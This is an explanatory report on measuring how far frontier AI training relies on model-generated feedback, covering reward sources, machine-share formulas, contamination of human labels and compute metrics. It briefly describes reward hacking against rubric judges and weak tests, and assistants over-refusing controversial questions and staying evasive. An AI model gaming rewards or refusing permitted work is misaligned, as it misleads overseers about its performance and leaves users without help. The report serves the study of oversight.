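# Measuring how much frontier AI training relies on model-generated feedback

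## Where training feedback comes from and who supplies it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Each is built around a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. Training adjusts these weights, and a large part of it depends on feedback, meaning judgements that one output is better than another or that an output meets some standard. When developers first trained chat assistants this way, paid human labellers supplied the judgements. AI models now supply many of them, at a fraction of the price. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on these methods, that the exact mix of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown.

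### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. A developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and, at every position, adjusts the weights to make the actual next token (a word or word fragment) slightly more probable. Nobody has to judge the network's predictions, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. The finished network can continue almost any passage, but it has no special tendency to do what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described this as a mismatch of objectives, since the network had learned to predict web pages and people wanted it to follow instructions.

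Developers correct the mismatch in post-training, which covers every later stage. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes the International AI Safety Report, notes that work on improving capabilities increasingly focuses on post-training.

InstructGPT is still the clearest example of how post-training works. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts (requests that a model answers), a step called supervised fine-tuning. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several model-produced answers, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward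 model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to favour answers that scored well. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Later recipes add to this outline. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe, uses imitation, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some developers skip the reward model in preference training and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

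Training signal is anything that changes the weights, whether it is text to imitate, a comparison or a reward. Feedback is the part of that signal that judges an output. For InstructGPT, the contractors' rankings were feedback, while the example answers they wrote were training signal only.

### Four sources of feedback

The oldest source of training feedback is a person choosing between two answers. Training on such choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It takes advantage of the fact that, as Lambert observes, people and models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale, often of five points with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. They then train a reward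 model, which gives each answer a score, to score the winner above the loser. In the standard formula, the predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to gather. Lambert reports that a fairly small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and that a typical contract delivers its data over six weeks. Another of his chapters, *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the cost of a single human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the cost of the same judgement from a model at less than a cent.

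*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that in RLHF a reward model, not a person, already does the scoring during training. It goes further by also replacing the human labellers for judgements about harm. The Anthropic team started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and wrote 16 short principles about harm. These principles and a few worked examples formed the "constitution".

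Their method has an imitation phase and a reinforcement phase. In the imitation phase, the assistant answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, critiqued its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote the answer based on the critique. The team ran this cycle four times per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement phase, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then received the conversation, one principle, and the two answers as options A and B. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to each letter as targets for training a reward model. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF. The researchers called this variant RLAIF, reinforcement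 learning from AI feedback.

The resulting reward model learned from 182,831 model-made comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so models supplied about 57% of the total. Crowdworkers evaluated the results in more than 18,000 head-to-head comparisons across 24 versions of the models. They found the models trained with this reward model clearly less harmful than those trained with human labels for harm. However, over-trained models became preachy or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

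Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with a long explanatory document, and says that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so training doesn't need preference judgments. *Tulu 3* named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and described it as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out the usual form. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In mathematics the check compares the answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs a suite of tests. A penalty that grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself limits how far training can change it. In one popular algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers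 that scored above the group's average more likely.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even with a sound verifier, a developer must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may want to reward style, consistency or brevity as well as correctness. Most of what people ask of an assistant also has no answer key.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to that remainder. A rubric is a written list of criteria for one task, and a model judge (a language model prompted to grade) decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. Some of its criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles, such as engaging language. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*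 (2026) turns the judge's decisions into a reward by giving each criterion a weight, positive for a desirable feature and negative for a flaw. An answer earns the absolute value of a weight by having the desirable feature or avoiding the flaw, and the reward is the total earned divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If a story rubric gives 5 points for a coherent plot, 3 for a distinctive voice and −2 for clichés, a story with a coherent plot, no distinctive voice and no clichés earns 5 + 2 out of 10, a reward of 0.7.

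A verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric reward. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows, a unit test is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, which a program can apply. Developers also combine verifiable rewards with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which a mixture beat either kind of reward alone. It also cites work in which rubrics penalised bad reasoning steps in mathematics that checking only the final answer would have missed.

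The names researchers use for training methods do not always show who is judging. In the strict sense, a reward is verifiable only when a program computes it and neither a person nor a model judges the output. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes its method as training with verifiable rewards, but a language model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether each criterion is met. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models scored sample answers against a rubric. The researchers kept the median score for each criterion and trained a smaller judge model to reproduce those results. This stage also counts as "verifiable" in the paper's terms because a program could check the match, but the program was largely checking agreement with other models.

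### Five roles behind one reward

"AI feedback" can therefore refer to quite different ways of dividing work between people and models. There are five jobs behind any reward: writing the task, writing the answer, writing the criterion, applying the criterion to the answer, and checking afterwards that the rewards produced the behaviour the developer wanted. The table shows two plausible ways to divide these jobs for a coding task (repairing a program that double-books meeting rooms) and two for an open-ended writing task (a short story set in a launderette).

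| Role | Coding, human tests | Coding, model tests | Story, human rubric | Story, model rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the task | Engineer | Model | User | Model |
| Wrote the answer | Model in training | Model in training | Model in training | Model in training |
| Wrote the criterion | Engineer | Model | Novelist | Model |
| Applied the criterion | Program | Program | Model judge | Model judge |
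| Checked the result | Engineer reads a sample | Separate test suite | Readers compare stories | Second model judge |

In both coding arrangements a program assigns the reward, so a record of who issued the scores would look identical. But where a model wrote the tests, the standard for a correct repair came from the model. If its tests never try a booking that starts at the minute another ends, a repair that fails only in that case gets full marks every time, even though the scoring program is working correctly.

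The story example shows more clearly that writing a criterion and applying it are separate tasks. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* belongs near the human-rubric column because experts wrote the criteria and a model applied them. The researchers then compared answers from before and after training to look for two forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task well. In one, answers met the wording of the criteria but lacked substance. In the other, answers exploited a judge's known biases, such as a preference for length. *Autorubric* (2026) divides the work in a similar way, with 402 prompts that have about seven expert-written criteria each. The model judge cost about $12 in total for 50 training steps. Even if the model in training had written only one answer each time it was given a prompt, that would have paid for roughly 12,000 verdicts on single criteria.

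In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on creative writing with no new human annotation. A model judge compared pairs of its outputs, using criteria that changed during training to keep the model from learning to please a judge with fixed criteria. After training, people preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

*Autorubric* used a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to test whether its gains depended on the judge that had given the rewards. The result suggested that they did not, but it was inconclusive. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. A human win rate is better evidence than a second model's rating, because two models may share a bias, but it still shows only what readers preferred, which may not be what the developer wanted.

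People and models sometimes share a role. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts in *Constitutional AI* and a model generated the other 140,335; the reinforcement phase added nearly a million more model-written prompts. People and models can also write the criterion together. According to the acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Amanda Askell was the primary author, and several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases provided first-draft text. People presumably chose and revised every word that stayed, but a form with one box for "author of the criterion" would not record the models' contribution.

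### Feedback, synthetic data and distillation

Two related terms are often used in place of model-generated feedback, which makes its role look larger or smaller than it is. The broader term is synthetic data, which Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, defines as any training data that an AI model generated at least in part. He calls this definition very broad. It covers prompts, example answers, rankings and whole documents. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic describes training Claude on model-written documents about its constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, and reports that this improved Claude's alignment. These texts are synthetic data and shape the model's behaviour, but they aren't feedback, because they don't contain assessments of the model's output.

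The critiques in *Constitutional AI* are harder to classify. A model judged each answer, but the researchers trained on the rewritten answer and left out the critique. Filtering raises the same difficulty. When a model scores a set of example answers and a developer trains on the better half, the training data contain no scores, even though the scores determined which answers were included.

Distillation loosely means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. In the technical sense, a "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. In both cases, when the teacher writes the text, the student gets no feedback on its own work. Developers increasingly use a variant, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token. Lambert describes the score as the logarithm of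 the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. A token scores about +0.69 if the teacher assigns it twice the probability that the student did, and about −0.69 if the teacher assigns it half.

On-policy distillation counts as model-generated feedback because a model judges output that the student produced, even though the pipeline contains no ranking or rubric. Distillation and feedback from a judge model can also overlap, as they do in the training of Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor. A judge model checks the coding model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint into the text where it finds one. Training then moves the coding model towards what it would have written with the hint in view, so the judgement affects the weights only through distillation.

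### Why anyone wants a measure

Feedback is the main way people shape what a model does, and Anthropic's assistants show how direct its effect can be. Before 2022, the company's labellers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Because they had traced the problem to the labels, they could change what training rewarded.

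When a model supplies the labels, a fault of this kind may be harder to find. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while model-made data are consistent but biased. Noise tends to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but bias does not, and it can pass into the trained model without any labeller seeing it. Anthropic acknowledges that training may have given its models mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the models being aware of it, and concludes that people must keep enough oversight and control to correct such errors. If a model with such a flaw is used as a judge, the flaw could affect how it grades later models.

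Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise the general form of this worry in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which covers the automation of AI research as a whole. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and they worry about the gap between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more decisions to review while people lose hands-on knowledge of the work. It can also narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time for review and supplying better tools. They want data because argument alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

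A rising share of model-generated feedback could mean that people are losing control of training, or that they are exercising it through the principles they write and the results they check. Bai and colleagues defended their method partly as a gain in human control, because people can read and debate 16 principles but cannot grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of private labels. When their models became too harsh, the researchers rewrote some of the principles and the behaviour improved. But they also warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions get made.

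## The case for counting the judgements that models make

The simplest way to measure reliance on model-generated feedback is to count the judgements that models make. Before a reward can change a model's weights, code must return a number, and the developer who wrote that code had to specify where the number comes from: a reward model, a model judge, a test suite or a file of human labels. If the developer also records the source in each line of the training log, one database query at the end of the run gives the total. This requires no estimates and no prior agreement on what good oversight looks like.

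Counts of judgements are also easier to compare across training runs than spending is. A share of judgements changes only when the number of judgements from some source changes, whereas a share of spending also changes when the price of a model call falls. A developer that keeps to one unit can compare this year's model with last year's, and a regulator could compare several developers if they all count in the same way.

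Counting the judgements also helps outsiders assess human oversight. Suppose models issue 14 million rewards in a run, one for each answer. A person who spent 30 seconds reading each answer would need about 117,000 hours, or 58 years of full-time work. Without interviewing the lab's staff or judging how good its model judges are, an outsider can conclude from the count that people read at most a small sample of the answers.

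### The formula and its units

Machine share is the fraction of feedback that models produced:

machine share = M / (M + H + P)

Here M is the number of items of feedback from models (both reward models and model judges), H is the number from people, and P is the number from programs such as test suites. P belongs in the denominator because rewards from programs change the weights just as other rewards do. Without P, a run that used unit tests for 99% of its rewards and a model judge for the other 1% would have a machine share of 100%.

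The formula requires a unit. The most familiar is the label, a single recorded judgement such as a choice between two answers. Even labels need a counting rule, because a contractor who ranks four answers has done one piece of work but settled six comparisons. If a lab counts rankings for people and comparisons for models, it undercounts the human work in this example by a factor of six.

A reward event is one score that reaches the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually produces many more reward events than labels, because a reward model can keep scoring new answers long after the labelling has stopped. Developers could also count tokens, which weights each reward by the length of its answer, or weight updates, the separate adjustments that training makes to the network. Updates are an attractive unit in principle because they are the point at which feedback changes the model.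 But one update usually averages the rewards for many answers, often from several sources, and dividing it among them takes further assumptions.

### Direct and traced shares in one run

In a hypothetical training run, a developer collects 1 million comparisons, 100,000 from people and 900,000 from an AI model, and trains a reward model on them. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores 10 million answers, a program checks another 6 million, and a model judge scores 4 million more against a rubric that people wrote. The developer could truthfully report any of four machine shares, depending on the rule for giving credit.

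| Machine share | Calculation (millions) | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 ÷ 1 | Who labelled the comparisons behind the reward model? |
| 70% | (10 + 4) ÷ 20 | Who issued the rewards? |
| 65% | (9 + 4) ÷ 20 | Who supplied the judgement behind the rewards? |
| 45% | 9 ÷ 20 | Who supplied it, if rubric scores count as the work of the rubric's authors? |

The 70% figure is the direct share, which credits whoever issued the score. The 65% figure is the traced share, which credits whoever supplied the judgement behind the score. To calculate a traced share, take each source's part of the rewards, multiply it by the fraction of the underlying judgement that came from models, and add up the results. In this run the reward model issued half of the rewards and had learned from comparisons that were 90% machine-made. The program issued 30% with no model involved, and the judge issued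 20% on its own reading of the answers:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65

InstructGPT shows why the direct share is not enough. A reward model issued all of its rewards, so the direct share was 100%, but the reward model was trained only on contractors' rankings, so the traced share was 0%. If OpenAI had replaced the contractors with a language model, the traced share would have risen while the direct share stayed at 100%.

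The traced share has its own weakness, which appears when a company automates its raters. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a September 2025 WIRED report on GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies Google with human raters. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters to train a system that could rate responses automatically, with the aim of replacing them. When such a system replaced the raters, the direct share of ratings would jump from 0% to 100%, but the traced share would stay at 0%. The traced share would still count the system's ratings as human long after the raters had left, even for kinds of answer they had never seen.

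Tracing also assumes that every comparison shaped every score equally. In *Constitutional AI*, models made all the comparisons about harm and none of those about helpfulness, so a single traced share of 57% would describe neither kind of judgement well. When models judge some subjects and people judge others, a lab should give a traced share for each subject.

The 45% figure has a more serious problem. It credits 4 million scores to the people who wrote the rubric, and they did set the standard. But a model that labels comparisons normally follows written instructions too. If people wrote the instructions for the 900,000 AI comparisons, the same reasoning would credit those to people as well, and the machine share of the whole run would fall to 0%. Even *Constitutional AI* would have used no AI feedback. This rule isn't much use for measuring machine judging, because it can count any amount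 of it as human.

A judge using a rubric still has to make decisions, but a program running a test does not, so the credit goes to whoever wrote the test. The 65% figure is based on the assumption that people wrote the tests. If a model wrote them, another 6 million rewards trace back to a model and the traced share rises to 95%, while the direct share stays at 70%.

A lab should therefore report both the direct and traced shares, here 70% and 65%, along with the counts behind them. If it publishes only one, it should be the traced share, because that shows whether a reward model learned from people or from another model. The 90% figure is used to calculate the traced share, but as a headline it would leave out half of the rewards, because the program and the judge did not use the comparisons. The lab should list the authorship of rubrics and instructions on a separate line and not subtract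 it from the machine share.

Changing the unit can change the result more than changing the rule for credit does. Suppose the answers scored by the reward model average 500 tokens, those scored by the judge average 1,000, and those checked by the program, which include long mathematical working, average 8,000. The program then accounts for 48 billion of the 57 billion tokens, and the direct share drops from 70% to 16%.

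Counting only the rewards that lead to an update can instead raise the direct share. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so a group in which every answer gets the same mark gives the model almost nothing to learn from. If that happens on half of the program's tasks because they are too easy or too hard, the count excludes 3 million rewards and the direct share rises to 82%.

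Reward events are still the best default, because they are already in the log and an auditor can recount them. But a developer can raise the direct share from 70% to 80% by having the reward model score twice as many answers to each prompt, without giving models any new kind of decision to make. Comparing two runs therefore requires knowing how many answers each one sampled per prompt.

### A small human set that steers 26 million labels

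In real pipelines, it is harder to attribute judgements to people or to models, because both often work on the same labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs, each a conversation with a preferred and a rejected answer, from more than 40 public sources. They cut the set to 26 million pairs and used it to train eight reward models, released in July 2025. The best, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the comparison.

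The pipeline began with 80,000 pairs, and a first stage of eight rounds added fewer than 1 million. In each round, people labelled a "gold" set and language models labelled a "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the software fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for the language models to judge. It fetched only two for a pair that the reward model got right with 75% confidence. The team gave the language models similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and merged the judgements of several models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

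The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no new human labelling. The pairs already had labels from their original sources, so the task was to find the bad labels. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. A pair stayed in the set only if its existing label agreed with the gold reward model and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

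Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. That is at most 1.9% of the final 26 million, so models produced 98% or more of the labels. The human share may be less than 0.5%, since fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or 80,000 to 120,000 in total. People outside the company had also labelled some of the public pairs. The team placed all of these in the first stage, so even if every first-stage pair had been one of them, human labels would make up only about 4% of the set.

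By count, models did nearly all of the judging, but the human labels had an effect far out of proportion to their number. Using an earlier version of the data, the team reran the first stage with language models and a reward model doing all of the filtering and no human guidance. After eight rounds, the full method had an average benchmark score of 83.0, compared with 74.5 for the version without people and 72.2 for the uncurated data. Human guidance therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement over the uncurated data. The experiment covers only the first stage, where people labelled perhaps a tenth of the pairs and at most about half.

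The best evidence for the second stage is a spot check of pairs that the two reward models had sorted. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those that it reversed. When two of Skywork's older reward models did the sorting together, people agreed with only 71% and 60%. The judgements in the small human set did carry over, though imperfectly, to millions of labels that no person made.

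But the "human" labels also relied partly on models. Annotators could consult search engines and leading language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, as long as they did not leave the whole decision to a model. For many factual questions, a model had marked each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. Liu and colleagues say they still consider this "human annotation".

Another of their experiments measured how much the tools contributed. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. Most of the benefit came from people and models working together. On matters of taste, people without tools agreed with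 the verified labels 76% of the time, compared with 84% for language models given human-labelled examples. This comparison probably favours the models a little, because the people who produced the verified labels had used tools such as search engines and language models.

The fairest way to credit the Skywork labels is to assign each one to the person or model that made the final decision on that pair. By this rule, the machine share of labels is at least 98%. A language model that got all its rewards from one of these reward models would have a direct share of 100% and a traced share of at least 98%. The human examples that guided the labelling models are a form of instruction, so a lab should report them where it reports who wrote its rubrics.

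The experiments are worth publishing beside the share, because they show how much a small amount of human work can do. But using them to adjust the share, by crediting people with four-fifths of the result, would confuse a gain in a benchmark score with a fraction of judgements. And when people and tools each make the other more useful, their separate contributions need not add up to 100%.

### When human labels come from models

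Skywork allowed its annotators to use models, but some annotators elsewhere use them against the rules, and the log then records a model's judgement as a person's. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. The projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted having "turned to AI" for help, and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

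Some contractors review the work of others, and part of their job is to catch AI use. The internal instructions forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI detection tool, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for signs such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell the annotator what made them suspicious, since that would make future AI use easier to hide. Mercor, an AI-training company that had employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

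Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an Inc. magazine investigation into a programme that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran between March 2023 and April 2024 to train Google's systems. Internal documents described a flood of spam that included "GPT-generated thought processes", and supervisors were advised to check entries with an AI-text detector called ZeroGPT. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

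Research supports the later distrust. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reviews the detection methods and concludes that they cannot yet reliably tell human responses from model-assisted ones. Detectors get much worse when someone paraphrases the text or when it comes from an unfamiliar field. The paper also surveys 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written responses from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written responses, but only 5 of the 44 had used a detection tool. Six had kept the suspect responses without marking or separating them. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported seeing the problem more often (60%), which suggests that some of the others were missing it.

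Measured rates of AI use vary widely with the workers and the task. The earliest estimates are from 2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize research abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then set a similar task on Prolific, a platform built for academic research, and found that about a third of workers used one.

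In a follow-up with 720 Prolific workers, the estimated rate of model use was 28% when the researchers set no restrictions. It fell to 16% when they asked workers directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image so that workers couldn't copy the text. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of the 31 workers whose responses contained strong signs of model use, such as pasted fragments of the ChatGPT interface, only 11 admitted it.

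Newer figures are further apart. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using a model. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). The groups were small, so the Prolific rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 19%, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. They found no sign of AI use in a separate Prolific group whom they asked not to use it.

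*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is another sign that contamination can be low. It collected answers from about 500 people on Prolific for a study that also included law students and lawyers, and a detector classed every comment they submitted as human. The paper also cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents could pass. Passing the check is good evidence that a respondent is not software filling in surveys unattended, but the check would not stop a person from copying an answer out of a chatbot. A detector's finding that a comment is human also deserves as much caution as a finding that it is AI-written.

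All of these studies looked mainly at written text, whereas a preference label is a click. A click has no style to examine, so a model's choice would be harder to spot, but clicking also takes so little effort that fewer people may bother to ask a model. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right only 67% of the time, against 91% for everyone else, although the chatbots they tried all answered it correctly. These participants probably used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. A contractor told Cox about choosing between outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one, which produces labels that come from a person but contain no honest human judgement.

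### Correcting the recorded human share

If a lab can estimate how many of its human labels really came from models, the correction is simple:

true human share = recorded human share × (1 − contaminated fraction)

Suppose that 80% of the labels are logged as human and 20% as model-generated, but models produced a fifth of the labels logged as human. The true human share is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. The model share is 36%, nearly twice the recorded figure.

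The correction matters most when a lab claims that much of its feedback is human. In the invented run above, people supplied only 100,000 of the 1 million comparisons. If a fifth of those came from models, the machine share of comparisons rises from 90% to 92%, and the traced share of rewards from 65% to 66%. With a recorded human share of 80%, the two rates from Xu and Malkin's survey give true human shares of 74% and 13%. Neither rate is a good guess for a frontier lab's contractors, who face closer checks and do different work. But if a lab reports a large human share without estimating contamination, the true share could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

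The contaminated fraction has to be a fraction of labels, but most studies count people. If a fifth of annotators use AI and produce 30% of the labels because they work faster, the true human share in the first example is 56%, not 64%. AI users may not work faster, though. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

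Nor can a lab simply use the fraction that a detector flags, because detectors miss some AI-made labels and accuse some honest annotators. The standard adjustment uses both error rates:

contaminated fraction = (flagged − false alarms) / (detection rate − false alarms)

If a check correctly flags 80% of AI-made labels, wrongly flags 5% of human ones and flags 35% of all labels, the estimated share made by AI is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 40%. If it flags only 5% of all labels, the estimate is zero, since false alarms alone would produce that many. Veselovsky and colleagues applied a correction of this kind in their first study on Prolific, and it raised their estimate only slightly, from 33.3% to 35.4%.

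The error rates are hard to find. The researchers had summaries from before ChatGPT, which they could safely treat as human-written, but a lab labelling the output of a new model has no equivalent. It could create one by assigning some annotators to use AI and others not to. Xu and Malkin tried this in a pilot with 88 students and found that people in a supervised room behaved differently from people online.

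Trying to prevent AI use can also make it harder to measure. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they lost their best evidence of AI use. They still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. In addition, 13.7% of responses arrived without keystroke data, perhaps because those participants had tampered with the page.

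For these reasons, a lab should give the corrected share as a range. If its evidence puts contamination between 5% and 30%, a recorded human share of 80% becomes 56–76%. Even the corrected share is an upper limit on genuine human judgement, because the formula removes labels that came from models but not those that people chose at random. The lab should also state which tools its annotators were allowed to use, because work done under different rules would all be logged as "human". For example, OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use Grammarly, while Skywork's annotators could consult GPT-4o.

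## The case for following compute and spending

Labs pay for both human and model feedback, and they already keep records of labellers' invoices and chip use. Measuring reliance on AI through spending and compute (the arithmetic that chips perform) therefore needs less new bookkeeping than counting judgements. It also avoids the argument over whether a ranking of four answers counts as one judgement or six, one for each pair.

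Compute reflects how much processing each judgement takes, which a count of judgements leaves out. A model judge that works through a 50-page proof before marking it uses thousands of times more compute than a reward model scoring a one-line greeting, yet each adds one judgement to the count. Outsiders can also estimate a lab's compute and spending without its help, from securities filings, press reports and satellite images of data centres. They have no comparable sources for the number of judgements in a training run.

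### Two metrics that labs could report now

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, two of which concern compute and money. The first, the distribution of compute use, is how many operations a company devotes to pretraining, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of its own models (for example, as coding agents) and serving customers. If internal use grows faster than customer use, the company is probably handing more of its research to AI rather than just getting bigger.

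They rate this metric as moderately to highly feasible because frontier companies probably already track their compute closely. A large pretraining run takes months of planning and needs reserved hardware. Sorting jobs into categories is harder, and they suggest software that tags each job sent to the cluster and each log of an internal chat or agent. The figures would be highly sensitive, since rivals could learn how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. Many companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. The split between categories can also change for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a more efficient algorithm or pressure from investors, and two companies may define the categories differently.

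The second metric is the capital share of research and development (R&D) spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

Total R&D spending includes labour, compute and everything else. As models take over work from staff, money should move from salaries to compute, raising compute's share of the total. Chan and colleagues consider this metric highly feasible, because companies already track R&D spending for their budgets and taxes, and tax law supplies a common definition. Disclosing it is only moderately sensitive, since it reveals no techniques. But the metric is ambiguous, because the share also rises when a lab trains a bigger model, pays more for chips or wastes compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect both metrics confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry.

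Outsiders can already work out a rough minimum for the capital share at three companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the AI industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. R&D compute was therefore 59% of spending, excluding the cost of running models for customers. The same calculation gives 51% for MiniMax and 60% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers, for parts of 2025. The true shares are probably higher, because the totals include non-R&D costs such as marketing. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, while MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs in order to list on the stock market.

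None of these breakdowns has a category for data, and neither metric isolates feedback. The compute used for model judging could be counted under post-training, experiments or internal use, depending on which team started the job. The capital share also barely changes when models replace human judges. A lab with an R&D budget of $1 billion might spend $600 million on compute and $10 million on human labels. If it replaced all those labels with model judgements at a hundredth of the price, its capital share would rise from 60% to 60.6%. A 3% rise in chip prices would have about the same effect.

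Both metrics therefore need two more line items. The first is compute used for grading, which should cover reward models, model judges, the filters that score text for a training set, and the teachers in on-policy distillation. The second is compute used to generate training data, such as prompts, example answers and model-written documents. The two should stay separate because generated training data is not feedback. The answers a model writes during its own reinforcement learning could count as either training or data generation, but counting them as training is simpler because they exist only to be scored and learned from.

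### What a judge costs in compute

The compute used for grading would be easy to calculate. A language model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter (weight) to read or write one token. Training on a token takes about 6 per parameter, because the software must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change.

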